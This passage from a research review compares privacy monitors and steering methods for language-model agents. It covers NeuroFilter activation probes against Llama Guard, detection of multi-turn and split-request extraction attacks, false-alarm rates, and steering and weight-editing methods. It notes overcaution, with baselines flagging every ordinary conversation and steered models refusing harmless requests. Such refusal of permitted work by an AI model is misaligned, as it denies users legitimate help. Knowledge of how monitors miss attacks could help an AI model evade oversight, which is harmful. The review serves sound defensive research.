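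NeuroFilter's baselines were Meta's general safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, and "agentic network firewalls", a system that uses language models to filter an agent's inputs, data and outputs. The agent ran on Qwen 2.5 7B in the single-message tests and on Qwen 2.5 32B in the conversation tests.

| | Single attacks missed | Ordinary messages flagged | Attack conversations missed | Ordinary conversations flagged or obstructed |
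|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NeuroFilter** | 0% | 0% | 0% | Probably 5% |
| **Llama Guard 4** | 0% | 75.69% | 65% | 100% |
| **Agentic firewalls** | Not tested | Not tested | 2.5% | 100% |

The firewalls stopped nearly all attacks by hiding the patient's key details, including those the insurance agent needed, so no ordinary conversation achieved its purpose.

Llama Guard did worse than chance on conversations, flagging every ordinary one but only 35% of the attacks. This is probably because honest insurance agents ask openly for policy numbers and current conditions, while attackers avoid saying what they want. A classifier that reacts to requests for personal data would therefore flag the agents more often than the attackers.

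But the comparison favours NeuroFilter, which was trained on labelled examples of these same attacks, while Llama Guard only had the privacy rules in its instructions. A fairer comparison would be with a small text classifier trained on the same examples. As Gao (2026) explains in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain anything about the request that the full input lacks. Activations may make the information easier to extract, but only a comparison with a good text classifier can show by how much. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites a case in which researchers used a model's activations on just a description of the nouns and entities in a text to predict fairly well whether the model would answer correctly.

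NeuroFilter's clearest advantage is its speed. The agent already computes its activations, so the detector adds only about 10,000 simple arithmetic operations per turn. In the conversation setting, this takes 0.063 milliseconds, compared with 379 milliseconds for Llama Guard and 2,820 for the firewalls. A complete reply took 6.03 seconds with or without NeuroFilter and 6.41 seconds with Llama Guard.

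Llama Guard can stop an attack faster than NeuroFilter, which has to wait for the agent's own model to process the message. With the 32-billion-parameter agent, blocking a message took 549 milliseconds with Llama Guard and 632 with NeuroFilter. Speed on ordinary replies matters more, though, because most users aren't attackers.

NeuroFilter also needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't have. Because of this kind of difficulty, Zhang and colleagues built LeakGauge, their detector of system-prompt theft, on token probabilities instead.

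### Plain probes and SAE probes

Das and Fioretto also built a single-message detector from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the later layers of Qwen 2.5 7B and measured how much more active each feature was on forbidden requests than on permitted ones. They added up the features' directions, weighting each by its difference in activity, and used the sum in the same way as *w*.

At its best layer, this detector was 99.58% accurate. It missed no attacks, and its roughly 20 errors on about 4,800 test messages were all false alarms, affecting about 0.8% of the ordinary messages. The plain probe made no errors at its best layer and did better than the SAE probe on average across layers. Training the SAE also took about four million times as much computation.

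This is a weak test of SAEs, because Das and Fioretto trained theirs on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. An SAE learns features for what its training text contains, and few children's stories mention billing codes or insurance claims. Given this, the SAE probe did perhaps surprisingly well. Their method also sums average differences instead of fitting a classifier to the features, so part of the gap may not be due to SAEs.

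Other researchers have had better results with SAEs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE probes outperformed plain probes when they used each feature's highest value across a text's tokens. Goodfire's SAE probes for personal data also generalized best from artificial to real messages.

The same 2025 study found that plain probes improve when a prompt about the task is added before the activations are read. This helped most when there was little training data or when the test data differed from it. A privacy monitor could add a question such as "Is this person entitled to what they are asking for?" and read the activation after it. The question might make the model compute an answer it would not otherwise have computed, and would add only a few tokens to process.

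### New attacks, new versions and new contexts

NeuroFilter's direction carried over to new styles of attack better than its threshold did. Das and Fioretto tested the detector on several automated attack methods that it had not been trained on, aimed at the same patient details. With a threshold tuned on the original conversations, it was slower and needed up to seven turns to catch all the attacks on GPT-OSS. With a threshold of zero, which flags any net drift towards a violation, it caught all the attacks from two of these methods within five turns, but raised slightly more false alarms on GPT-OSS.

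They also tested attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. On 450 such attacks and 450 ordinary conversations, new probes exceeded 80% accuracy after three turns and peaked above 90%. The dataset covers hate speech, criminal advice and many other topics, so the result shows that the method can detect gradual attacks in general but reveals little about privacy.

Updating the agent's model is a bigger problem. Das and Fioretto trained probes on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and ran them on the version trained to follow instructions. The probes lost accuracy in most layers, although they still did well in several of the later layers. The results were similar for two other pairs of models. A developer should therefore retrain the probe after every update, which takes little effort if the labelled examples still exist. Storing the model's numbers less precisely to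 save memory made little difference.

A new context also requires new examples. NeuroFilter learns the norms its builders define, and Das and Fioretto state that it isn't designed to detect violations outside them. Their privacy directions for insurance and scheduling were nearly perpendicular, so a hospital that used the same agent for insurance claims, appointments and staff records would probably need three probes. Someone would also have to write down what each kind of recipient may know, and a probe trained on incomplete rules would miss the violations those rules left out.

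### Leaks that nobody asked for

An agent can leak information even when no one is attacking it. In the PrivacyLens example about John's lunch with a recruiter, the request for help is benign, so a monitor for malicious requests should let it through. Das and Fioretto used the PrivacyLens situations but added malicious requests written by a language model, so they did not test whether NeuroFilter can catch leaks that follow benign requests.

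PrivacyLens reports a leakage rate and an adjusted leakage rate. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) explains that the adjusted rate counts only helpful actions, so an agent can't get a good score by doing nothing.

*Privacy in Action* reran PrivacyLens with a prompt telling the model to respect privacy. When asked, the model correctly classified the information as sensitive 98.0% of the time, but it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases. It rarely mentioned privacy in the reasoning it wrote before leaking, so a well-timed reminder might prevent many of these leaks.

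*PrivGate* (ICML 2026) uses an internal signal to determine when to give such a reminder. It computes a privacy score from the residual stream and makes the model reason explicitly about the disclosure only if the score is high. The method requires no fine-tuning. On PrivacyLens, it reduced leakage by an average of 62.6% while using 15.9% more tokens. The reduction is relative, so a leakage rate of 33.1% would fall to about 12%.

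The study reports that the privacy signal is present even when the model goes on to leak the information. This suggests that models represent privacy, at least in part, even when nobody asks them for a judgement. But they may represent only that the information is sensitive, and not that this recipient should not have it.

That distinction could also explain why PrivGate seems to contradict NeuroFilter. PrivGate's signal reportedly works well in situations unlike the ones it was found in, whereas NeuroFilter found unrelated directions in different contexts. A signal for sensitive topics could easily work across contexts, because health and money are sensitive in many settings. But a probe that has to distinguish last week's hospital visit from last year's is learning a rule specific to insurance claims.

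Detecting sensitive topics may be enough for PrivGate's purpose. If a doctor briefs a specialist, the score will probably be high, but the only consequence is that the model thinks for longer before sharing the diagnosis. The approach is more likely to fail on information that seems innocuous, such as the home address of a woman hiding from a stalker.

The explicit reasoning may contribute more than the signal that triggers it. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, argue that judging a disclosure requires reasoning about its context, and they prompt models to do this without any internal signal. Wang and Zhang greatly reduced photo leaks just by telling models to check privacy norms. To measure what the signal contributes, researchers could trigger the same reasoning equally often but at random, or use a text classifier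 as the trigger.

A model's reasoning can also leak private data. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that models with access to private data used it freely in their reasoning, even when told not to reveal it there. In 9.4% of the cases the researchers annotated, parts of the reasoning ended up in the answer. A developer who uses PrivGate should therefore hide the reasoning from the recipient.

A static test such as PrivacyLens may also underestimate the problem, as Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* argues. It describes a live version in which agents use real tools, such as Gmail, and email each other. PrivacyLens also can't measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm, because every situation in it contains something the agent should withhold.

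### False alarms

Tests like the insurance one contain equal numbers of attacks and ordinary conversations, but in everyday use attacks are rare. Suppose an insurer's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 100 of them are attempts to extract forbidden details. If a monitor catches all 100, the number of false alarms depends on how often the monitor flags the other 99,900.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
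|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, which is probably NeuroFilter's rate in the conversation test, 98% of the alarms would be false. NeuroFilter refuses when it raises an alarm, so it would turn away nearly 5,000 honest users to stop 100 attackers.

False positives accumulate when a monitor checks every message. Gao calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages will flag 40% of harmless conversations with ten messages and 64% of those with 20, if its errors are independent. Errors within a conversation are probably correlated, which would make the increase smaller. Even so, the false-positive rate per message can be much lower than the rate per conversation, which is what a user experiences.

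A low false-positive rate is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases without a false alarm, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a rate of 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000. NeuroFilter's conversation test had perhaps 20 independent harmless cases. Its single-message test had about 2,400 ordinary messages, but these came from just 40 prompts, so they are much weaker evidence than 2,400 independent messages would be.

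A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every attack when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose a monitor scores 100 ordinary messages and ten attacks. Six ordinary messages score higher than every attack, and the other 94 score lower than every attack. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that allows at most five false alarms catches no attacks.

Gao found that a monitor for AI agents reading text with hidden malicious instructions had an AUROC of 0.92 but, with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed those instructions. Two other monitors, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, caught 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to detect. None of these monitors was for privacy, but the AUROCs reported for privacy probes also don't show how many violations the probes would catch at a given false-alarm rate.

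### Probes with a second check

One remedy is to use a probe that needs little compute to select conversations for a slower, more accurate model to review, as Das and Fioretto suggest for NeuroFilter. In the insurer's case, a probe with a 5% false-positive rate would send the reviewer 5,095 conversations instead of all 100,000. If the reviewer cleared 98% of the false alarms and confirmed all the real attacks, only about 100 false alarms would remain, and half of the final alarms would be real. However, the reviewer would have to apply the relevant privacy norms. Llama Guard 4 flagged every ordinary insurance conversation, so it would not have cleared any of the false alarms.

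Google and Anthropic have developed systems of this kind for other dangers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that pairing them with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy while using little compute. The work informed probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's system monitors for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), which reviews both systems.

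No company appears to have announced a similar monitor for inappropriate disclosures. Rakuten's probes detect personal data by its form, and so does Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2026 to mask such data in text. Anthropic's system would be a better basis for a privacy monitor than Google's probes in one respect, because it examines the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, while Google's probes examine only the messages. A violation can occur in the reply, as when an assistant writing a note about shifts mentions a colleague's illness unprompted.

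## Changing privacy behaviour by steering

A monitor reacts to what a model is doing, whereas steering changes the model's activations as it writes to try to prevent leaks. Steering is worth using only if it leaves other behaviour intact. A steered assistant should still be able to draft a letter, and it should still tell the specialist about the patient's depression. Most steering studies report the reduction in leaks, but fewer examine usefulness closely, and hardly any measure how often the steered model still shares information it should.

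### Three directions at once

Wang and colleagues steer along one direction for each of the three parts of a norm they had probed, which are information type, recipient and transmission principle:

h′ = h + α (v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)

Each direction has length 1, and they apply the edit to five layers. To find the recipient direction, for example, they apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations for prompts that differ only in who is asking. For comparison, they steer along a single privacy direction taken from their logistic regression probe.

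On the paper's own role-plays with Llama-3.1-8B, steering at strength 1 cut the leakage rate from 42.5% to 21.5% with the single direction and to 0.5% with the three directions. The main results table gives 5.0% for the three directions, but this seems to be a slip, because the paper also reports a 98.8% reduction. That matches 0.5% (1 − 0.5/42.5 = 0.988), while 5.0% would be a reduction of only 88.2%.

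The role-plays resemble the examples that produced the directions, so results on ConfAIde's Tier 3 stories are more informative. The table shows how often each model leaked the secret.

| Model | No steering | One direction, strength 0.5 | Three directions, strength 0.5 | Three directions, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.1% | 47.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.5% | 39.6% | 33.0% | 15.2% |
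| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 68.5% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.7% | 58.5% | 27.4% | 43.3% |

Steering with three directions worked better than steering with one in every model, and leaks fell sharply in Llama-3.1-8B. But in Llama-2-7B the method made leaks more common, and doubling the steering strength increased them further.

The poor results of steering with a single direction may not be entirely due to the direction itself. When Wang and colleagues trained the direction into the weights of Llama-3.1-8B instead of adding it to the activations, leakage on ConfAIde fell to 8.5%. But the same training raised leakage from 18.0% to 46.7% on PrivaCI-Bench, a test based on privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR.

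### How much of the gain is lost competence?

An appendix reports how steering affected Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 200 ordinary instructions unrelated to privacy. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Steering | Leaks, ConfAIde | Leaks, PrivaCI-Bench | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 18.0% | 4.58 | 4.76 |
| One direction, strength 0.5 | 47.4% | 10.0% | 4.13 | 4.61 |
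| Three directions, strength 0.5 | 2.6% | 15.3% | 1.04 | 2.53 |
| One direction, strength 1 | 21.9% | 64.7% | 1.07 | 2.40 |
| Three directions, strength 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The setting that cut leaks to 2.6% also cut helpfulness from 4.58 to 1.04, almost the lowest possible score. Wang and colleagues call this loss manageable and suggest using a lower strength, but the model is already close to useless at 0.5, the strength they give as an example.

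The second score, which counts incoherent replies as failures, should have caught this problem. At strength 1, 90% of the steered model's role-play replies passed, yet its answers to ordinary instructions got the minimum score for coherence. Perhaps the steering garbles ordinary answers but not role-play replies, or the judge wrongly rates garbled replies as discreet. Reading a few dozen of the replies would show which.

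Lost competence doesn't explain everything, though. Three perpendicular directions of length 1 add up to a vector of length √3, so three directions at strength 0.5 are about as strong as one direction at 0.87. The natural comparison is therefore one direction at strength 1, which damaged helpfulness and coherence about as much. By this judge's count, that badly damaged model still leaked 21.9% of the secrets on ConfAIde and 64.7% on PrivaCI-Bench, so the choice of directions matters too.

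Steering along the single direction at strength 0.5 gave the most usable result in the table. It nearly halved leaks on PrivaCI-Bench and kept helpfulness above 4, but it doubled leaks on ConfAIde.

Refusals might explain this odd pattern. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer in most of the ConfAIde stories. Weak steering could disrupt those refusals and let secrets out, while stronger steering disrupts the whole reply. This would explain why leakage with the single direction rose and then fell as the strength increased. It would also explain why leakage rose to between 53% and 63% when Wang and colleagues used each of the three directions alone at strength 0.5, although using all three together nearly eliminated it. They instead suggest that each direction covers only part of the norm and the model needs all three. Steering along three random directions of the same length would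 help decide between these explanations.

### Which way is more private?

PCA finds an axis but doesn't identify which end of it is more private. The recipient prompts aren't labelled for whether the disclosure is appropriate, so someone has to decide which direction to steer in.

A further experiment suggests that this choice is fragile. Wang and colleagues rebuilt their directions for all five parameters of contextual integrity, adding the data subject and the sender. Steering along the recipient direction alone had originally cut leaks on the role-plays from 42.5% to 18.5%, but with the rebuilt direction it raised them to 53.0%. The directions for information type and transmission principle also switched from reducing leaks to increasing them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two extra directions add noise, but those directions aren't used when steering along one of the original three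 alone. A flipped sign or a different choice of layers seems a more likely cause.

Labels don't fully solve the problem. The single direction comes from a probe trained on appropriate and inappropriate disclosures, and it originally points towards "appropriate". Wang and colleagues reverse it, so their steering pushes activations towards "inappropriate". This may make the model withhold information because it represents the disclosure as a violation, just as models refuse harmless requests when researchers add a harm direction.

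Zhang and colleagues steer in the opposite direction, towards acceptable cases. This might improve the model's behaviour, or it might just make the model treat every case as acceptable. Both teams report improvements, which is hard to explain if the two axes represent the same thing and affect behaviour in the same way.

### A vector from Solove's taxonomy

Zhang and colleagues built their vector from 500 violations and 500 acceptable cases and tested it on 12 models. The SALAD privacy score, the safety rate described earlier, rose in eight models, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The table shows two successes and two failures. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

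| Model | SALAD privacy score | Accuracy at recognising violations | ToxiGen accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-it | 33.5% → 57.5% | 76.2% → 78.3% | 45.6% → 47.5% | 3.11 → 3.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2% → 82.3% | 50.9% → 56.3% | 42.7% → 42.7% | 3.18 → 6.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.5% → 76.6% | 67.7% → 75.5% | 57.1% → 55.4% | 3.69 → 5.10 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 82.7% → 74.9% | 49.6% → 68.7% | 41.2% → 54.8% | 2.92 → 4.54 |

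The method worked best on Llama-3-8B-it, which gave many more safe answers with almost no change in perplexity. Mistral-7B improved almost as much, but its perplexity doubled. Zhang and colleagues accept any perplexity below 8 because GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored 8.6. This threshold is lenient for models that started at around 3.

They also chose the steering strength separately for each model and layer by trying a range of values, and don't mention using separate questions to do so. Picking the best of many settings tends to exaggerate gains, yet three models still got worse.

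Steering made all three of those models better at recognising violations. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, recognised more violations but gave fewer safe answers. Steering can therefore improve a model's judgement of other people's conduct while making its own conduct worse, which fits the gap between judging and acting described earlier.

Vectors from related models gave mixed results. Llama-2-7B-chat hardly responded to its own vector, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on privacy examples and took a new vector from it. Steering the original model with this vector raised its SALAD score from 77.3% to 78.7%. When they steered Llama-2-13B-chat with a vector from the version without chat training, its score dropped from 82.7% to 58.6%. Vectors from language models also worked in some models that process images. One of these models made 22 safe choices out of 42 with steering, up from 12.

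The ConfAIde scores in the same study are hard to interpret. Models rated how acceptable various uses of personal data were. Zhang and colleagues treat lower ratings as better, but they also count moving closer to people's ratings as an improvement. In one part of the test, people's average rating was −62. Steering moved Llama-3-8B-it from −79 to −67, which is worse by the first standard and better by the second.

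### What a change in toxicity scores can show

Llama-2-13B-chat's ToxiGen score rose from 41.2% to 54.8% when researchers steered it for privacy. One possible explanation is that the model represents privacy and toxicity in overlapping ways, but there is also a more mundane one.

Here, ToxiGen tests whether a model can tell if a statement about a minority group is hateful. Four of the 12 unsteered models scored between 42.7% and 43.0%, which suggests that each gave the same answer to almost every question. If so, always giving the other answer would score about 57%. A vector that switched a model's usual answer could therefore raise its score by 14 points without making it any better at recognising toxicity.

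The privacy results for Llama-2-13B-chat support this suspicion. Before steering, the model seems to have given the same verdict on nearly every text in the violation test, but it did not do so afterwards. The model chooses between two options in both tests, so steering could have improved both scores by stopping it from choosing the same option almost every time.

ToxiGen scores rose in five of the six chat models but in none of the six base models, which have had no chat training. If the concepts of privacy and toxicity overlapped, scores would probably have risen in the base models too.

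It is just as risky to treat a missing side effect as proof that the concepts are separate. Steering raised Mistral-7B's SALAD privacy score by 19 points and left its ToxiGen score unchanged. But SALAD measures what a model writes, while ToxiGen measures how it classifies other people's statements, so a steering vector might well make a model write less toxic text without changing its ToxiGen score.

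Refusal is another possible link between privacy steering and toxicity. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness and sycophancy. This changed how often the models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. Under one type of attack, the cosine between a trait's vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in this effect in five of the six models. These results don't imply that openness and harm are the same concept.

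When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the side effects typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. Alignment with refusal predicted the side effects well, but directly caused only a small part of them. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. For the same reasons, a privacy vector perpendicular to a toxicity direction could still affect toxicity.

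### Leaks in written reasoning

In *SALT*, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) tried to steer models away from leaking private details in the reasoning they write before an answer. In their test, an assistant has a user's personal details and must decide which ones a task requires. In one sample output, the task is to recommend a film, and the question asks about the user's health. The model names the user's sleep apnoea in its reasoning, then refuses to answer.

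Batra and colleagues ran the models on part of the data, then took the average activation before responses that leaked and subtracted the average before responses that did not. They labelled responses by what the model itself did, so it is clear which end of the direction is more private. They chose the steering strength using a second part of the data and tested it on 2,912 further cases.

In QwQ-32B, the share of cases with a leak in the reasoning fell from 72.7% to 59.5%, while the score for correct and coherent answers rose from 81.2% to 84.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaks fell from 38.5% to 31.6%, but the answer score also fell, from 75.8% to 71.0%. In the third model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, leaks fell from 7.7% to 5.3%. This was the largest relative reduction, at 31.2%, but the model's answer score was only about 10%, so its low leak rate may be due to its limited ability.

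The gains and drawbacks are both modest, and QwQ-32B still leaked in most cases. It is also unclear how such a simple method works. Batra and colleagues edit the activation only at the last token of the input, and only in the last layer. If the edit applies to that layer's output, it can directly affect only the first token of the response, because no later layer can pass the change on to other tokens. A different first token could still lead to different reasoning, but then a random vector might also reduce leaks, and Batra and colleagues don't report testing one.

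### Removing weights shared with other safeguards

In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) present SPIN, a method that permanently edits a model. They noticed that fine-tuning a model to handle privacy better made it worse at avoiding unfair or discriminatory answers. In Qwen2-7B, the privacy score rose from 74.1% to 82.7%, but fairness fell from 66.8% to 36.5%. They suspected that some weights serve both purposes and that training pulls them in conflicting directions.

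To find such weights, they ran the model on privacy questions with known answers and scored each weight *w*:

importance of w = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

*L* is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the known answer, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which *L* changes with the weight. Their product with the weight, w × ∂L/∂w, estimates how much *L* would change if the weight were zero. Qian and colleagues also scored the weights on fairness questions. They then zeroed the weights that ranked highest on both lists, except any that mattered for general abilities. In Mistral-7B, they zeroed about 30 weights out of roughly 59 million in each module they edited.

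Privacy and fairness scores improved in all four main models. Qwen2-7B went from 74.1% to 84.5% on privacy and from 66.8% to 75.0% on fairness, with almost no change on general tests. Removing random weights did not reliably improve both scores, so the choice of weights matters. Deleting weights that are important for privacy can improve privacy because the formula uses absolute values, so it also picks out weights that make good answers less likely.

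Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with toxic content in place of fairness. The table shows the share of responses that an automated judge rated appropriate, first for privacy questions and then for requests involving hateful, violent or otherwise harmful content.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned for privacy | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74.1% / 67.2% | 82.7% / 45.0% | 81.6% / 71.9% |
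| Mistral-7B | 66.4% / 53.0% | 78.1% / 40.2% | 72.2% / 57.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 37.6% / 39.8% | 49.0% / 36.7% | 44.9% / 42.3% |

The fine-tuning raised the privacy score but lowered the score for harmful content. If a single signal for caution governed privacy as well as toxicity and harm, strengthening it should have improved both scores. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues described earlier, fine-tuning damaged privacy judgements but hardly affected how models handled malicious tasks, so the two studies together resemble a double dissociation.

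The resemblance is loose, because the studies used different models and tests. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may also weaken a model's general safeguards, in which case the privacy examples would merely have restored one of them. The researchers also selected those examples partly by searching for the phrases "privacy" and "personal information", so the models may have learned to be careful about the topic of privacy.

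SPIN's gains could reflect a greater readiness to refuse. The edited Qwen2-7B used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. In one test question, a user asked whether the model could identify a nephew from his voice. The original model explained how voice recognition works, which the judge counted as a privacy failure. The edited model said it couldn't identify anyone by voice, and passed. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a good score may reflect sensitivity to the topic rather than understanding, and that telling the two apart remains an open problem. The edited model also declined to say who lived at a certain address, and it would probably decline to give out the accountant's advertised office address too.

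### Steering with sparse autoencoders

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) is one of the few steering studies to score privacy separately from other aspects of safety. Morise used safe and unsafe responses to harmful requests to pick ten SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B, then steered the model along them while it answered 100 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around its safety training. A second model rated the answers from 0 to 5 on 11 aspects of safety.

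With the best version of the method, the score for harmlessness rose from 4.47 to 4.86 and the score for avoiding hate speech from 4.83 to 4.97. The privacy score stayed at 4.95. That left almost no room for improvement, so the unchanged score doesn't show that these features have no effect on privacy. An answer gets full marks for privacy if it neither reveals nor asks for personal data, and most jailbreak prompts presumably don't involve any.

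A related score, for not disclosing sensitive material such as passwords, rose from 4.07 to 4.11. Neutral content scores 4, and only answers that actively prevent a disclosure score 5, so an average near 4 mostly means that there was nothing to disclose. Running the same steering on ConfAIde's stories would be far more informative, because it would show whether steering with features chosen for general harm also makes a model keep secrets.

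SAE steering can have wide side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features involved in refusal made a model more resistant to attacks but worse on several benchmarks, even on safe questions with no apparent connection to refusal. PrivacyScalpel, by contrast, blocked email addresses with little loss of general knowledge.

The type of edit may explain part of the difference. PrivacyScalpel's ablation sets features to zero, which has no effect when they are already inactive. Features for email addresses, for example, should be inactive during a physics question. Amplifying a feature can change the activations even when the feature is irrelevant. If there is a feature that promotes leaks, removing it might therefore cause fewer side effects than amplifying a feature for discretion.

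A feature's label is a poor guide to how well it steers a model. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by how well short descriptions predicted when their features would fire, and again by how well those features steered the model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs of SAEs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when the comparison included only the features with the strongest effect on the model's next word. A feature that fires reliably on private information may therefore do little to make a model more discreet, and the features that would make it more discreet may have no obvious connection to privacy.

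Steering should also be compared with simply telling the model what to do. In the photo-sharing test described earlier, an instruction to check privacy norms cut Qwen3-VL-8B's leaks from 80% to 13%, and the model still shared 90% of the photos it was supposed to share. We can't tell whether any of the steering experiments described here matched that result, because none reports how often the steered model still made the disclosures it should have made. PrivGate combines the two approaches by using an internal signal to decide when the model should stop and think.
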